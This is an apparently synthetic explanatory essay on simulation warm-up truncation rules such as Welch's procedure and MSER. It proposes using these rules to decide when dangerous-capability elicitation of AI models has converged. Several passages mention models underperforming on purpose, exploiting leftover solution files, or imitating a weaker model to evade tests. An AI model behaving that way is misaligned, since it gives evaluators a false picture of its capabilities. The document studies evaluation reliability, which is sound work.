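# Simulation Warm-up Rules as a Test of Whether AI Capability Elicitation Has Converged

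## Simulation warm-up, capability elicitation and the question that links them

A warm-up rule is a statistical procedure for deciding how much of the beginning of a simulation's output to discard. Analysts who simulate queues, factories or fluid flows need one because every simulation has to start from some state, and the convenient choice is seldom typical. People who test artificial intelligence (AI) models for dangerous abilities face a problem that looks similar. Their first attempts to get a model to do a task often fall short of what it can do, and they must decide when they have tried hard enough to report that the ability is absent. Whether a warm-up rule could determine that point is an open question.

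### A queue that starts empty

A simulation of a pharmacy counter with one server usually starts with no customers, a state that analysts call "empty and idle", so the first customer does not wait. Each later customer's wait equals the previous customer's wait plus the previous customer's service time, minus the gap between their arrivals, or zero if the result is negative. Long waits have to build up from earlier ones, so the first few customers wait less than customers do in the long run.

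A textbook chapter on simulation, *Statistical Analysis Techniques for Warmup Detection*, gives figures for one such queue, whose true long-run average wait is 1.63 time units. In ten runs, the average wait of the first 20 customers ranged from 0.19 to 1.60. All ten averages were too low, and their mean was 0.68, less than half the true figure.

Longer runs reduce this error but don't quite remove it. In ten much longer runs of the same queue, the average wait was 1.574 with every customer included and 1.604 when the analyst dropped the first 3,000 customers of each run. Dropping them halved the shortfall from 0.060 to 0.030, but it also left fewer observations, so the standard deviation between runs rose slightly, from 0.125 to 0.129. With only ten runs and that much spread, an improvement of 0.03 could be luck, and the chapter treats the comparison as only suggestive.

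The warm-up period, or initial transient, is the early part of a simulation's output that still reflects the arbitrary starting state. The truncation point is the number of initial observations to discard under a given rule, which is 3,000 in the example. A replication is an independent run of the same simulation, with the same starting state and rules but new random numbers.

Write F_i(x | I) for the probability that customer number i waits no longer than x, given that the simulation started in state I. If this probability approaches the same F(x) as i grows, whatever the starting state I, then F is the steady-state distribution, and its mean is the long-run average the analyst wants. Steady state is thus the condition in which the probability distribution of the output no longer changes with time. The queue itself still grows and empties for as long as the program runs, and in some replications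 the counter may be empty again when the warm-up period ends. Discarding the warm-up data gains nothing in such a replication, but it helps on average over many, because after a long enough warm-up the simulated counters are in a more representative mix of states than they were at the start.

Analysts have to choose the cut-off from the simulation's output because they don't know the steady-state distribution. If they knew it, they could start the simulation from it and would need no warm-up rule. Alexopoulos and Kelton (2017), in *A Concise History of Simulation Output Analysis*, describe the usual practice, which is to find an index d after which the output is nearly stationary, make several independent replications, delete the first d observations of each, and average the rest. They call finding a suitable d a very challenging problem. If d is too small, every replication is biased in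 the same direction, so adding replications makes the estimate look more precise without removing the bias.

Some processes have no steady state. Computer scientists who measure the speed of programs on virtual machines (software that often speeds up a program while running it) also wait for a warm-up to finish before they start timing. But Antoch, Binder and colleagues (2026) report in *Experimental Evaluation Methodology for the Era of No Steady Performance* that recent studies have shown that small deterministic test programs often never settle at a steady peak, even under tightly controlled conditions.

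### Why a test result depends on elicitation

AI developers run dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model could add to severe risks, such as the development of biological weapons or serious cyberattacks. A capability here is something the model can do, as opposed to something it tends to do. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body on its members' practices, gives an example. If experts believe that a lack of laboratory skill stops novices from making a biological weapon, evaluators test whether the model can guide a novice through the laboratory protocols.

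When the answer is no, the evaluators have a negative capability result, which is a report that a model did not show a specified dangerous capability. Anthropic reported one for its model Claude Mythos 5.1. According to *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, Anthropic ran automated tests and tests with human participants before the release. It wanted to know whether the model could substitute for the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need to design and deploy a novel chemical or biological weapon. It concluded that the model could not.

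How informative such a conclusion is depends on how the evaluators elicited the model's capabilities. Elicitation is work done on a trained model to bring out its best performance. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, lists the main techniques in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. Evaluators can prompt the model to plan or to break a task into parts. They can give it a command line, a Python interpreter or internet access, or have it produce many answers and pick the best. They can also build a scaffold, which is software around the model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure for working in steps, or set several copies of the model to criticise one another's work. Fine-tuning, which is further training on the kind of task in question, is also a form of elicitation.

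AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. An evaluator who tries only one plain prompt may therefore measure performance closer to that of a much weaker model, while a skilled or malicious user will try more than that. AISI also describes elicitation as part science and part craft, with methods that transfer poorly between models and tasks, so evaluators cannot assume that the best method for last year's model is still the best.

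Success is stronger evidence about a model's capability than failure is. A model that genuinely completes a dangerous task once can do the task. Evaluators have to check that the success is genuine, because models sometimes find a solution file left in the test environment or look up the answer online. A model that fails may lack the skill, but it may also have misread the instructions, refused, run into a broken tool, run out of its allotted tokens or underperformed on purpose.

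Repetition addresses only one of these explanations, bad luck. Suppose a model succeeds on one attempt in a hundred under a given setup, meaning a fixed combination of model, prompts, scaffold, training settings and budget. If attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no success in 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. The evaluators would need 299 attempts to push that chance below 5 per cent, and 299 failures would still be evidence about that setup only. With a better scaffold, the same model might succeed half the time, and no number of repeats under the old one would reveal it. For this reason, AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* counts under-elicitation among the limits of pass rates such as Pass@k, the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

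Tests set only a lower bound on a model's capability, and this is not in dispute. Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, calls it a commonplace and proves that no behavioural test can expose a model that exactly imitates a weaker one. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, named adequate elicitation as a core assumption behind AI evaluations. They wanted regulators to make developers state and justify such assumptions, but argued that many could not yet be justified well. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) likewise says current tests are "not yet sufficient to rule out a given harmful capability". How much elicitation would be enough, and how anyone would know, remains unsettled. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

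The Frontier Model Forum recommends that evaluators put as much effort into elicitation as the relevant attackers realistically would, given their resources and the techniques available to them. This standard depends on a judgement about the attackers, whereas a warm-up rule would depend on the record of the elicitation itself.

### The proposal

Under the proposal, evaluators record every elicitation attempt on a model in order, with its score. They treat the early attempts, made with clumsy prompts and half-working tools, as a warm-up period. To find where performance settles, they apply a truncation rule from simulation. This can be Welch's procedure, in which the analyst chooses the cutoff by eye from a smoothed curve, or the marginal standard error rule, which calculates it with a formula. They then estimate a success rate from the attempts after that point. If the rate is below the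 level of concern, they accept the negative result. If performance never settles, they cannot report a negative result and must continue eliciting.

Leaving early attempts out of the reported score is already common practice. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of governments that includes the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, advises evaluators in *Best Practice* (2026) to use one set of test items for adjusting prompts and settings, and to keep another untouched for the final reported run, after tuning is complete. The proposal would add a statistical test of whether tuning is complete.

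The parts of the two problems correspond roughly as follows.

| In the simulation | In elicitation | How well they match |
|---|---|---|
| One observation, such as one customer's wait | One scored attempt at the task | Doubtful: one unchanging program generates all the waits, but evaluators change prompts and tools between attempts |
| One run | One elicitation campaign on one model | Fair |
| Starting state, empty and idle | Default prompt and tools | Fair |
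| Replication | A second campaign that starts afresh | Doubtful: fresh random numbers make runs independent, but two teams may share methods and blind spots |
| Steady state | A success rate that further attempts no longer change | Doubtful: a new technique may raise the rate again |
| Steady-state mean | Settled success rate | Doubtful: the analyst wants an average, the evaluator wants the model's best |

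The first doubt comes from the guidance of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which describes elicitation as an experimental process in which evaluators keep adjusting the protocol and record what they changed and why. This is like replacing the server in a simulated queue between customers. The doubt about steady state arises because elicitation results can go out of date, unlike the long-run average wait of a simulated queue. The Frontier Model Forum warns that abilities out of reach when a model is released may be within reach months later, through better prompts or tools, and suggests giving test results a limited period of validity.

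The rules remove early observations within each run but keep every run, including the first. Suppose that evaluators run five campaigns of 200 attempts each and a rule puts the truncation point at 60. They drop attempts 1 to 60 from every campaign and keep the remaining 140, for a total of 700. If one team used a poor scaffold throughout, its last 140 attempts stay in the data and count as much as any other team's.

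Searches of the web and preprints up to December 2026 found no work that uses Welch's procedure or the marginal standard error rule to certify that elicitation is complete. The idea is therefore a proposal by analogy, and there appears to be no record of its use in AI evaluation to judge it by.

The closest published work is optstop, a software package from AISI for deciding when to stop repeating the trials of an evaluation. Pilditch (2026) sets out two stopping rules in *Knowing When to Stop*. The first ends sampling when the credible interval around the estimated score (the range that contains the true value with a stated probability, 97 per cent by default) becomes narrower than a chosen width, such as 0.05. If that hasn't happened, the second ends sampling when the interval has stopped narrowing. In nine test settings, each with about 200 items and ten repeats per item, these rules would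 have avoided 57 to 97 per cent of the trials, with scores that differed from those of the full runs by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1.

The package also has a safeguard for rare successes, because a single success can be what a test is meant to find, as AISI's *Optimal stopping* explains. When the estimated success rate is below 1 per cent, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the threshold, so sampling continues for longer. None of the nine settings triggered this safeguard, because the lowest score was about 5 per cent, but Pilditch tested it separately.

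The resemblance to a warm-up rule is fairly superficial, though. Optstop measures how precisely evaluators know the score under their chosen setup, and a precise score can still be badly elicited. Its statistics also require the trials within a group to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Warm-up rules, by contrast, exist because the first observations differ systematically from the later ones. Pilditch cites none of the simulation literature on warm-up, and warns that the stopping decisions may not be valid if the model drifts during the evaluation or if the evaluator picks items adaptively. Trials in an elicitation campaign are even less exchangeable, because people rewrite the prompt when the last one fails.

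## How Welch's procedure and the marginal standard error rule choose a cut-off

In *Automating Warm-up Length Estimation*, Hoad, Robinson and Davies counted 44 proposed methods for finding a truncation point, ranging from reading a graph to formal statistical tests. Robinson noted in 2002 that few of the published methods were in use, and that the main one among practitioners, "other than guessing", seemed to be looking at a plot of the output. Welch's procedure makes this visual inspection more careful, and the marginal standard error rule (MSER) replaces it with a formula.

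### Welch's procedure

A single run is usually too noisy to show where the warm-up period ends. In the pharmacy queue, an early customer may wait a long time by chance and a late one not at all. Peter Welch's procedure of 1983 therefore averages several runs before anyone looks at the plot. Law (2023), in *Design and Analysis of Simulation Experiments Using Three Simple Statistical Formulas*, still calls it the simplest and most general technique available. Mahajan and Ingalls (2004), in *Evaluation of Methods Used to Detect Warm-up Period in Steady State Simulation*, give it in four steps:

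1. Make n replications of m observations each, and write Y_ji for observation i of replication j. The textbook that supplied the pharmacy example recommends at least five replications.
2. For each i, average across the replications: A_i = (Y_1i + … + Y_ni) / n. A_10, for instance, is the average wait of the tenth customer in every run. Chance variation shrinks by a factor of √n, but the effect of the empty start remains because all the runs share it.
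3. Smooth the averages. Choose a window w, no larger than m/4, and replace each A_i with the mean of the 2w + 1 averages centred on it. With w = 2, the smoothed value at i = 10 is the mean of A_8 to A_12. Near the start, where there are too few earlier values, use a narrower window: A_1 stays as it is, and the value at i = 2 is the mean of A_1 to A_3.
4. Plot the smoothed values and choose the point beyond which the curve looks level. This is the truncation point for every replication.

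A level curve doesn't establish a steady state, because the plot shows only the mean and the spread of the output can still be changing.

The user has to choose the number of runs, their length and the window, and then decide what counts as level. The usual advice is to take the smallest window, w, that makes the curve look smooth. A wider one blends warm-up values into averages up to w places later, so the output can seem to level off later than it does. Mahajan and Ingalls found w = 10 enough for runs of 1,000 hourly observations. To make the judgement of level less subjective, they asked 25 people to read each plot and averaged their answers.

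Two readings of the pharmacy queue gave cut-offs that differed by about a factor of two. One plot in the textbook suggested dropping the first 3,000 customers. The next part of the book, *Performing the Method of Replication-Deletion*, reports a new simulation of the same queue, with ten runs of 30,000 minutes and about one arrival per minute. This time the waiting times seemed to settle after about 6,000 customers, and the queue length after 5,000 minutes. The author used the larger figure for both because different measures of one system can settle at different speeds.

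Both readings used a cumulative average, the mean of all values up to each point, instead of a moving window. Cumulative averages always include the early values, and Hoad and colleagues warn that they often lead analysts to cut too late. Hoad and colleagues also rejected Welch's procedure for automatic use because a program would need a reliable definition of "smooth" and "flat".

### The marginal standard error rule

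MSER needs no plot and works on a single run. White and Minnox (1994), in *Minimizing initialization bias in simulation output using a simple heuristic*, proposed deleting the number of observations that makes the confidence interval around the remaining mean as narrow as possible. Take a run Y_1, …, Y_n and a possible truncation point d, and let M_d be the mean of observations d + 1 to n. The criterion is

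MSER(d) = [(Y_{d+1} − M_d)² + … + (Y_n − M_d)²] / (n − d)²

and the rule selects the d that makes it smallest. Dividing the sum of squares by n − d once gives the variance of the remaining observations. Dividing by n − d again gives the estimated variance of their mean, provided that the observations are independent. The square root of that is the standard error in the rule's name. A 95 per cent confidence interval would multiply it by about 1.96, but this constant is the same for every d and doesn't affect which one wins.

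Suppose a clerk counts the people in a queue at the end of each hour for 12 hours and records 1, 3, 6, 9, 7, 8, 10, 7, 9, 8, 6 and 8. The criterion at several truncation points is as follows.

| d | Observations kept | Their mean | Sum of squared deviations | MSER(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 6.83 | 73.67 | 0.512 |
| 1 | 11 | 7.36 | 36.55 | 0.302 |
| 2 | 10 | 7.80 | 15.60 | 0.156 |
| 3 | 9 | 8.00 | 12.00 | 0.148 |
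| 4 | 8 | 7.88 | 10.88 | 0.170 |
| 5 | 7 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.204 |
| 6 | 6 | 8.00 | 10.00 | 0.278 |
| 10 | 2 | 7.00 | 2.00 | 0.500 |
| 11 | 1 | 8.00 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

Apart from the last row, which we set aside for now, the minimum is at d = 3. The analyst therefore deletes 1, 3 and 6, which raises the estimated mean from 6.83 to 8.

The rows around the minimum show the trade-off between removing bias and losing data. Moving from d = 2 to d = 3 deletes the 6. This cuts the sum of squares by 23 per cent but the divisor by only 19 per cent (from 100 to 81), so the criterion falls. The next step deletes a 9, an ordinary value for this queue. This cuts the sum of squares by 9 per cent and the divisor by 21 per cent, so the criterion rises. In a long run, deleting one more observation lowers the criterion only if that observation lies more than about 1.4 standard deviations (the square root of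 2) from the mean of those still kept. However, MSER compares all values of d, so it can delete ordinary observations to remove an extreme one that comes after them.

K. Preston White gave much the same explanation in a 1997 paper that Hoad and colleagues quote. The rule reduces bias by "removing initial observations that are far from the sample mean", and stops where losing more data would widen the confidence interval again. White offered this as an alternative to minimising the mean squared error. That error is the average squared distance between the estimate and the true value, and equals the squared bias plus the variance. An analyst can't calculate it from a run, because the bias depends on the unknown true mean.

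Later work brought the two closer together. White and Robinson (2010), in *The problem of the initial transient (again), or why MSER works*, take up a suggestion that White had made with William Franklin two years earlier, that MSER works because its criterion approximates the mean squared error. A simple case shows roughly how. Suppose the observations are independent and have the same variance σ², but their expected values μ_i may still be drifting. If k = n − d observations remain and μ̄ is the average of their expected values, then the expected value of the criterion is

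(k − 1)σ²/k² + [the sum of (μ_i − μ̄)² over the k observations]/k²

The first term is close to σ²/k, the variance of the mean. The second is zero if the expected values have stopped changing and positive if part of the warm-up is still in the data. It therefore acts as a penalty for bias, although it doesn't equal the squared bias. Because it depends only on differences among the retained observations, the penalty is also zero if their expected values are all wrong by the same amount.

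White and Robinson add that the aim is not to find the most representative state from which to start counting. In the example, d = 5 gives the same mean as d = 3, but it uses seven observations instead of nine, and the criterion is more than a third larger. Some authors now expand MSER as "Mean Squared Error Rule", which fits this account. Hwang's University of Virginia dissertation uses that name and reports that even experienced modellers have been slow to adopt the rule or have misunderstood it.

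MSER(d) is useful for comparing truncation points within a run, but its minimum does not measure how accurate the final estimate is, so the analyst needs another method for the error bar. Waiting times in a queue are not independent, and the formula therefore understates the uncertainty. Law demonstrates the size of the problem with a queue whose server is busy 90 per cent of the time. Each run lasted 15,000 minutes, and Law dropped the first 5,000 and calculated an ordinary 95 per cent confidence interval from the rest as if the observations were independent. Only 36 of the 500 intervals (7.2 per cent) contained the true mean.

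### Batches, end points and the half-run rule

The usual form of the rule is MSER-5. The analyst divides the run into batches of five consecutive observations, averages each batch and applies the formula to the averages. A run of 1,000 observations becomes a series of 200 averages, and a cut after the twelfth average deletes the first 60 observations. Batching smooths out some of the noise, so a single unusual observation has less influence on the cut.

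The last row of the table shows why the rule needs a safeguard at the end of the run. A single observation equals its own mean, so MSER(n − 1) is always zero, and applying the formula literally would delete everything but the final value. A few similar values at the end of a run can also make the criterion very small by coincidence, and if the last two are equal, it is zero at d = n − 2. Hoad and colleagues therefore ignore the standard errors calculated from the last few points, five by default. In the example, this excludes d = 7 to d = 11 and leaves d = 3 as the minimum.

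They also reject any truncation point in the second half of the run. Such a cut may mean that the warm-up lasts beyond the halfway mark, that the output has not reached a steady state at all, or that neighbouring observations are so strongly correlated that the run holds too little information. It may also be a leftover end-point error. In each case, the remedy is to collect more data and reapply the rule to the longer run until the cut falls in the first half.

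With several replications, MSER can give a different truncation point for each run, whereas Welch's procedure gives one for all of them. *Interval estimation using replication/deletion and MSER truncation* (Sánchez and White, 2011) corrects for the unequal lengths of the truncated runs by weighting the replication means. An analyst can also combine the two approaches. Hoad and colleagues found that MSER-5 worked better on the average of five replications than on single runs. They had also seen cases in which MSER-5, applied to a curve smoothed by Welch's method, picked the point where a person would say the curve flattens.

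### Deciding what to delete and when to stop

MSER determines what to delete from a run of a given length. Deciding when to end the run is a separate problem, called run-length control. The formula gives some d for any run of two or more observations. The analyst may have to extend the run under the half-run rule, but a cut in the first half doesn't mean that the run is long enough.

The 12-hour queue passes the half-run test, with d = 3. But a 95 per cent interval for its mean is about 8 ± 0.9, even if the hourly counts are independent. Estimating the mean to within 0.1 would require nearly 600 observations after the warm-up.

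Law says there is no definitive way to choose the run length for a steady-state simulation, except that it should be much longer than the warm-up. For a model of a factory, Law used Welch's procedure to choose a warm-up of 15 days, then made ten replications of 115 days each. The estimated output was 120.29 ± 0.63 jobs a day at the 90 per cent confidence level, an interval that included the 120 jobs that arrived each day. *Performing the Method of Replication-Deletion* cites a rule of thumb that a run should be at least ten times as long as the part deleted. It calls this a "catch 22" because the analyst has to choose a run length before knowing how much to delete.

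Fluid dynamics has the same two decisions, and long simulations make both expensive. Fumarola, Liosi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow behind the Imperial Front Wing*, simulated 3 seconds of air flow around a racing-car wing. They started from the output of a simpler turbulence model and applied MSER to the forces on the wing to find where the influence of that start ended. The rule put the cut at 2.125 seconds, which left 0.875 seconds for averaging. A separate criterion decided when to stop: the standard deviation of the forces had to fall below 0.5 per cent of their mean. (The published figures for drag, a standard deviation of 0.004 and a mean of 0.596, come to about 0.7 per cent.)

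The cut came 71 per cent of the way through the run, so the half-run rule would have required another 1.25 simulated seconds with the same cut. At the reported average of 84 seconds of computing per time step, the original run took about 29 days on 48 computer nodes, and the extension would have added 12 days. Fumarola and colleagues describe their choice as a compromise between computing time and accuracy. Average velocities at a test point behind the wing had converged, but the variances had not, so the data support conclusions about the mean flow better than about its fluctuations.

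Other engineers have built the two decisions into one program. In *A Framework for Initial Transient Detection and Statistical Assessment of Convergence*, Scandurra, Alexias and de Villiers (2025) look for the minimum of a standard error calculated backwards from the end of the run. The square of this standard error is almost identical to the MSER criterion, except that it divides by k(k − 1) instead of k², where k is the number of remaining observations. They repeat the search while averaging neighbouring values to remove small dips caused by noise.

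The program then applies two tests to the remaining data. The first corrects the confidence interval for correlation between observations and requires it to be narrower than a tolerance the user sets. The second fits a straight line to the data and requires the line's total rise or fall to stay within the same tolerance, because the interval can be narrow even when the data drift slowly. On an artificial signal whose warm-up ended at about 200 seconds, the program put the end at 207 seconds. In one aerodynamics simulation, it would have stopped after 424 of 590 iterations, with an error of 0.015 per cent in the mean.

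### The Heidelberger-Welch procedure

Philip Heidelberger and Peter Welch combined a test for a steady state with a stopping rule in *Simulation Run Length Control in the Presence of an Initial Transient* (1983). Their procedure is a closer model for elicitation than the marginal standard error rule alone, because evaluators also have to decide whether to continue eliciting.

The test comes from Lee Schruben's *Detecting Initialization Bias in Simulation Output* (1982). The analyst subtracts the overall mean from every observation and keeps a running total of the differences, which starts at zero and must end at zero. If the output is stationary, the total fluctuates randomly and, after suitable scaling, behaves approximately like a Brownian bridge, a random path fixed at both ends. If the early observations are too low, the total falls far below zero before returning to it.

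In the 12-hour queue, the total drops to −10.5 after the third observation and then climbs back to zero. If we delete the first three observations and recalculate the mean, the total stays between 0 and 2. Twelve observations are too few for a real test, but the test measures this difference between the two paths.

To judge whether a fall is larger than chance would produce, the analyst needs to know how variable the output is after accounting for correlation between observations. Heidelberger and Welch (1981), in *A Spectral Method for Confidence Interval Generations and Run Length Control*, had already shown how to estimate this from the output's spectrum, which describes how much of its variation is slow and how much is fast. They estimate the spectrum at zero frequency because slow variation matters most for the uncertainty of a long-run mean. They use the same estimate to calculate the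 confidence interval.

In the version now common in statistical software, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Test the whole run. If it fails, delete the first 10 per cent and test the rest, then delete 20 per cent, and so on up to half the run.
2. If every test fails, there is no usable estimate yet, and the analyst needs a longer run.
3. If one of the tests succeeds, calculate a confidence interval from the observations that remain. Stop if it is narrow enough for the purpose, and otherwise extend the run and start again.

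An evaluator who followed this scheme could run out of budget without a result, either because scores were still changing or because the estimate was too imprecise. MSER on its own has no such outcome. AISI's optstop package addresses precision but doesn't test for a trend.

In Heidelberger and Welch's experiments, when the warm-up was strong, the stationarity test reduced bias in the estimates, narrowed the intervals and shortened the runs. When there was no warm-up, the test made the results only slightly worse. It was weakest when the run was short compared with the warm-up. The test could then miss the warm-up altogether, and the procedure gave unreliable estimates and intervals.

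## How often truncation rules miss an unfinished warm-up

Nobody knows the true steady-state mean of a real simulation, so researchers test truncation rules on artificial data whose mean they know. In these tests, MSER usually removes most of a warm-up that ends during the run. It is much less reliable when the warm-up hasn't finished by the end of the run, and mathematicians have proved that no rule can be reliable for every simulation.

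### Tests on data with a known answer

Hoad and colleagues wanted a rule that software could apply automatically. They cut their list of 44 methods to six, mainly by dropping those that needed human judgement or had a poor record for accuracy. They also dropped the formal tests for initial bias, including Schruben's, on which the Heidelberger-Welch procedure relies. When repeated on one series, such tests switched several times between detecting bias and not detecting it, which is awkward for a procedure that stops at the first pass. *Some New Results on the Initial Transient Problem* (Glynn, 1995) analyses Schruben's test mathematically. The test's ability to detect a warm-up depends on the size of the initial error and on how strongly neighbouring observations are correlated.

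Five of the six shortlisted methods failed on easy data, where the warm-up was obvious to the eye. Two needed very large numbers of replications, one usually returned no answer, and two cut far too early. In series with a warm-up of exactly 400 observations, those last two put its end at observations 17 and 1.5 on average, while MSER-5 put it at 407.

Hoad and colleagues then ran a much larger test of MSER-5. Each series had 1,000 observations of steady data, with a known error added to the first 100 or 400. They varied the size, direction and shape of this error, the kind of noise and the correlation between observations, and they used both single runs and averages of five replications. They ran each of the 2,016 resulting combinations 100 times, for a total of 201,600 runs.

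In 92.6 per cent of the runs, the truncation point fell in the first half of the series, as the half-run rule requires. Of the other runs, 88 per cent came from the most strongly correlated type of data. When Hoad and colleagues lengthened those series, the truncation point always moved into the first half by the time the length had doubled.

Among the valid runs, MSER-5 removed at least 95 per cent of the initial error in just over 64 per cent of cases. It did so in 76 per cent of cases when the data were averaged over five replications, and in 52 per cent when they came from single runs. When the error stayed constant and then stopped abruptly, MSER-5 removed more than 99 per cent of it in over 98 per cent of cases. It did worst when the error declined exponentially, because much of such an error is a long tail smaller than the noise.

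Truncation improved the final estimate overall. Hoad and colleagues calculated a confidence interval for each type of data from its 100 repeats. Truncation raised the share of these intervals that contained the true mean from fewer than 8 per cent to about 80 per cent, and it never turned a correct interval into a wrong one. This is a fairly strict test, because averaging 100 repeats leaves so little noise that even a small remaining bias is detectable.

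### Series that never reached a steady state

Another set of series had either no warm-up or one that lasted for all 1,000 observations. In the second case, the right response is to reject the cut and collect more data.

| Error in the series | Right response | What MSER-5 did |
|---|---|---|
| None | Delete nothing | Deleted nothing in about 71 per cent of cases |
| Declining throughout, all shapes together | Reject | Rejected 61 per cent |
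| Declining exponentially | Reject | Accepted nearly 90 per cent |
| Oscillating, with an exponential decline | Reject | Accepted nearly 65 per cent |
| Constant throughout | Reject | Deleted nothing in most cases |

An exponential decline is easy to miss because most of the change comes early. In one of these settings, the steady data are independent, with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. The error starts at about 4.7 and halves roughly every 100 observations, so by the middle of the run it has shrunk to 0.15 and is hard to see in the noise. On average, the MSER-5 criterion is smallest near observation 300, which is well inside the first half, so the half-run rule accepts the cut. But the remaining 700 observations are too high by an average of 0.12, which is three times the standard error of their mean. The analyst would report a mean of about 1.12 ± 0.07, although the true mean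 is 1.

Hoad and colleagues left the constant error in the last row out of the 61 per cent figure because nobody could detect it from the data. If the true mean is 10 and every observation is 3 too low, the series fluctuates around 7 exactly as a steady series with a mean of 7 would. MSER, Welch's procedure and Schruben's test therefore cannot detect the error, and a longer run with the same error only narrows the confidence interval around 7.

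The case that matters most for elicitation is a false plateau, where evaluators mistake a plateau for the ceiling. A plateau is a stretch in which measured performance stops rising under the present setup. The ceiling is the best performance that any elicitation within a stated range of methods and resources could reach. For example, a model whose scaffold has a broken web browser might succeed on 20 per cent of attempts throughout, although it could manage 60 per cent with a working one. The record is flat, so the truncation rule deletes little or nothing.

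Repairing the browser halfway through a campaign produces an abrupt step in the record, the shape that MSER-5 handled best. The rule can therefore locate an improvement that has already happened, but a flat record doesn't show whether one is still possible.

### Why a longer run may not help

The usual remedy for a doubtful truncation point is to collect more data. Wang and Glynn (2016) proved in *On the Marginal Standard Error Rule* that, as a run grows without limit, MSER's truncation point depends on where a certain random walk (a running total of random steps) reaches its minimum.

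A rough derivation shows where such a walk comes from. Let μ be the steady-state mean and σ² the variance of a single observation. If the run is very long and d is small by comparison, the part of the MSER criterion that changes with d is proportional to

W(d) = [2σ² − (Y_1 − μ)²] + … + [2σ² − (Y_d − μ)²]

The rule picks the d that minimizes this total. Observations within √2 standard deviations of the mean raise the total, so in steady state it tends to climb and its minimum usually comes early.

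In the standard textbook queue with a server busy 90 per cent of the time, the number of people present has a long-run mean of 9 and a variance of 90. An empty queue contributes 2 × 90 − 9² = 99 to the total. Every other length below the mean also raises the total, and only a queue of 23 or more lowers it. In a long single run that starts empty, the short queues at the beginning therefore don't lead MSER to cut anything, and extending the run doesn't change those early steps.

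Averaging replications helps. With five replications, the variance falls to 18 and an empty start contributes 36 − 81 = −45, so the rule begins to delete early observations. This is consistent with the gain from averaging that Hoad and colleagues measured.

Wang and Glynn combined their result with simplified models of how queues fill and drain to produce two non-pathological examples in which at least one version of MSER misjudges the length of the warm-up. They concluded that a rule's success depends on which quantity the analyst measures, and that the standard test problems are much too narrow. The 64 per cent figure therefore describes a designed mixture of artificial series, not the probability that MSER will work on a new simulation.

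However, failing to detect an unfinished warm-up often adds little error in queueing models. *Measuring the Initial Transient* (Wang and Glynn, 2014) studied reflected Brownian motion, a continuous random path that cannot fall below zero and approximates a busy queue. Starting anywhere from empty to about twice the long-run mean caused no more bias in the estimated mean than a typical steady-state starting point would. For an analyst who wants an error of 10 per cent or less, random variation outweighs the start-up bias even from a start at ten times the mean. Evaluators have no comparable assurance about default prompts and tools, which can be a very poor starting point.

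### Averages settle before extremes

Almost all the published rules test for a stable mean, but other features of the output can take longer to settle. Eickhoff, McNickle and Pawlikowski (2007), in *Detecting the Duration of Initial Transient in Steady State Simulation*, calculated how response times (waiting plus service) change in a queue that starts empty and whose server is busy 95 per cent of the time. The mean converged at about the same pace as the sixth decile, the response time that 60 per cent of customers stay below. Lower deciles settled sooner and higher ones later. A truncation point late enough for the mean may therefore be too early for the slowest tenth of customers.

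Eickhoff and colleagues also described series on which a rule based on means can fail. If the mean is constant but the spread keeps growing, the process never settles, yet one early rule that counts how often the output crosses its mean still returns a truncation point. If the output cycles regularly, Welch's procedure can average the cycle away when the smoothing window is about as long as the cycle.

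Their own method compares whole distributions. The analyst runs about 100 replications, which gives 100 response times for the first customer, 100 for the second, and so on. A statistical test then compares the sample at a possible truncation point with samples from a later stretch at least ten times as long as the deleted part. If the distributions differ, the analyst moves the cut later and collects more data. In one artificial series whose warm-up ended at observation 100, the estimates clustered around 90.

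A high quantile is closer than a mean to the best performance evaluators are looking for, but a method that needs 100 separate elicitation campaigns would be hard to use.

### Why no rule works for every simulation

Better statistics cannot entirely prevent truncation rules from missing an unfinished warm-up. In *Stationarity Detection in the Initial Transient Problem*, Asmussen, Glynn and Thorisson (1992) asked whether a single rule could detect steady state in every simulation in a broad class.

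Asmussen and colleagues worked with Markov chains, processes that move from state to state with probabilities that depend only on the current state. In a simple queue, the state can be the number of people present. If the queue has no maximum length, the states are 0, 1, 2 and so on, a countably infinite state space. They considered only chains that can get from any state to any other, don't cycle through groups of states in a fixed order, and return to each state within a finite average time. Such a chain has exactly one steady-state distribution and approaches it from any start.

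An implementable rule, in their sense, watches the simulation for a finite time, may use random numbers of its own, and then stops. It doesn't know the chain's transition probabilities, which simulation programs seldom calculate explicitly. When it stops, it has to produce a state drawn from the steady-state distribution, whatever the chain and wherever it started. Asmussen and colleagues proved that no implementable rule can do this for all well-behaved chains on a countably infinite state space, even approximately. The argument goes roughly as follows:

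1. Take any rule and any chain that starts in state 0. Because the rule stops after a finite time, there is some number A such that, with 99 per cent probability, neither the run nor the rule's answer goes above A.
2. Build a second chain with the same transition probabilities in states 0 to A. Above A, let it stay where it is on almost every step and otherwise move as the first chain would.
3. The second chain seldom gets above A, but it stays there for so long that it spends more than 99 per cent of its time there in the long run.
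4. Until a run goes above A, the two chains behave identically. The rule therefore stops at the same point for both, with 99 per cent probability, and gives the same answer.
5. For the second chain, that answer is almost certainly wrong. It lies between 0 and A, where the chain spends less than 1 per cent of its time.

The 99 per cent can be any figure short of 100, so no rule can guarantee even a poor approximation.

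In the queue whose server is busy 90 per cent of the time, more than 65 people are present in only about one step in a thousand, counting each arrival or departure as a step. A run of 1,000 steps that starts empty has less than a 1 per cent chance of reaching that level. Suppose a second queue is identical except that each step with more than 65 people lasts a million times as long on average, perhaps because the computer system slows drastically when crowded. In the long run, the second queue spends about 99.9 per cent of its time with more than 65 people, but a run of 1,000 steps from empty would almost always look the same in both queues.

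### What outside knowledge adds

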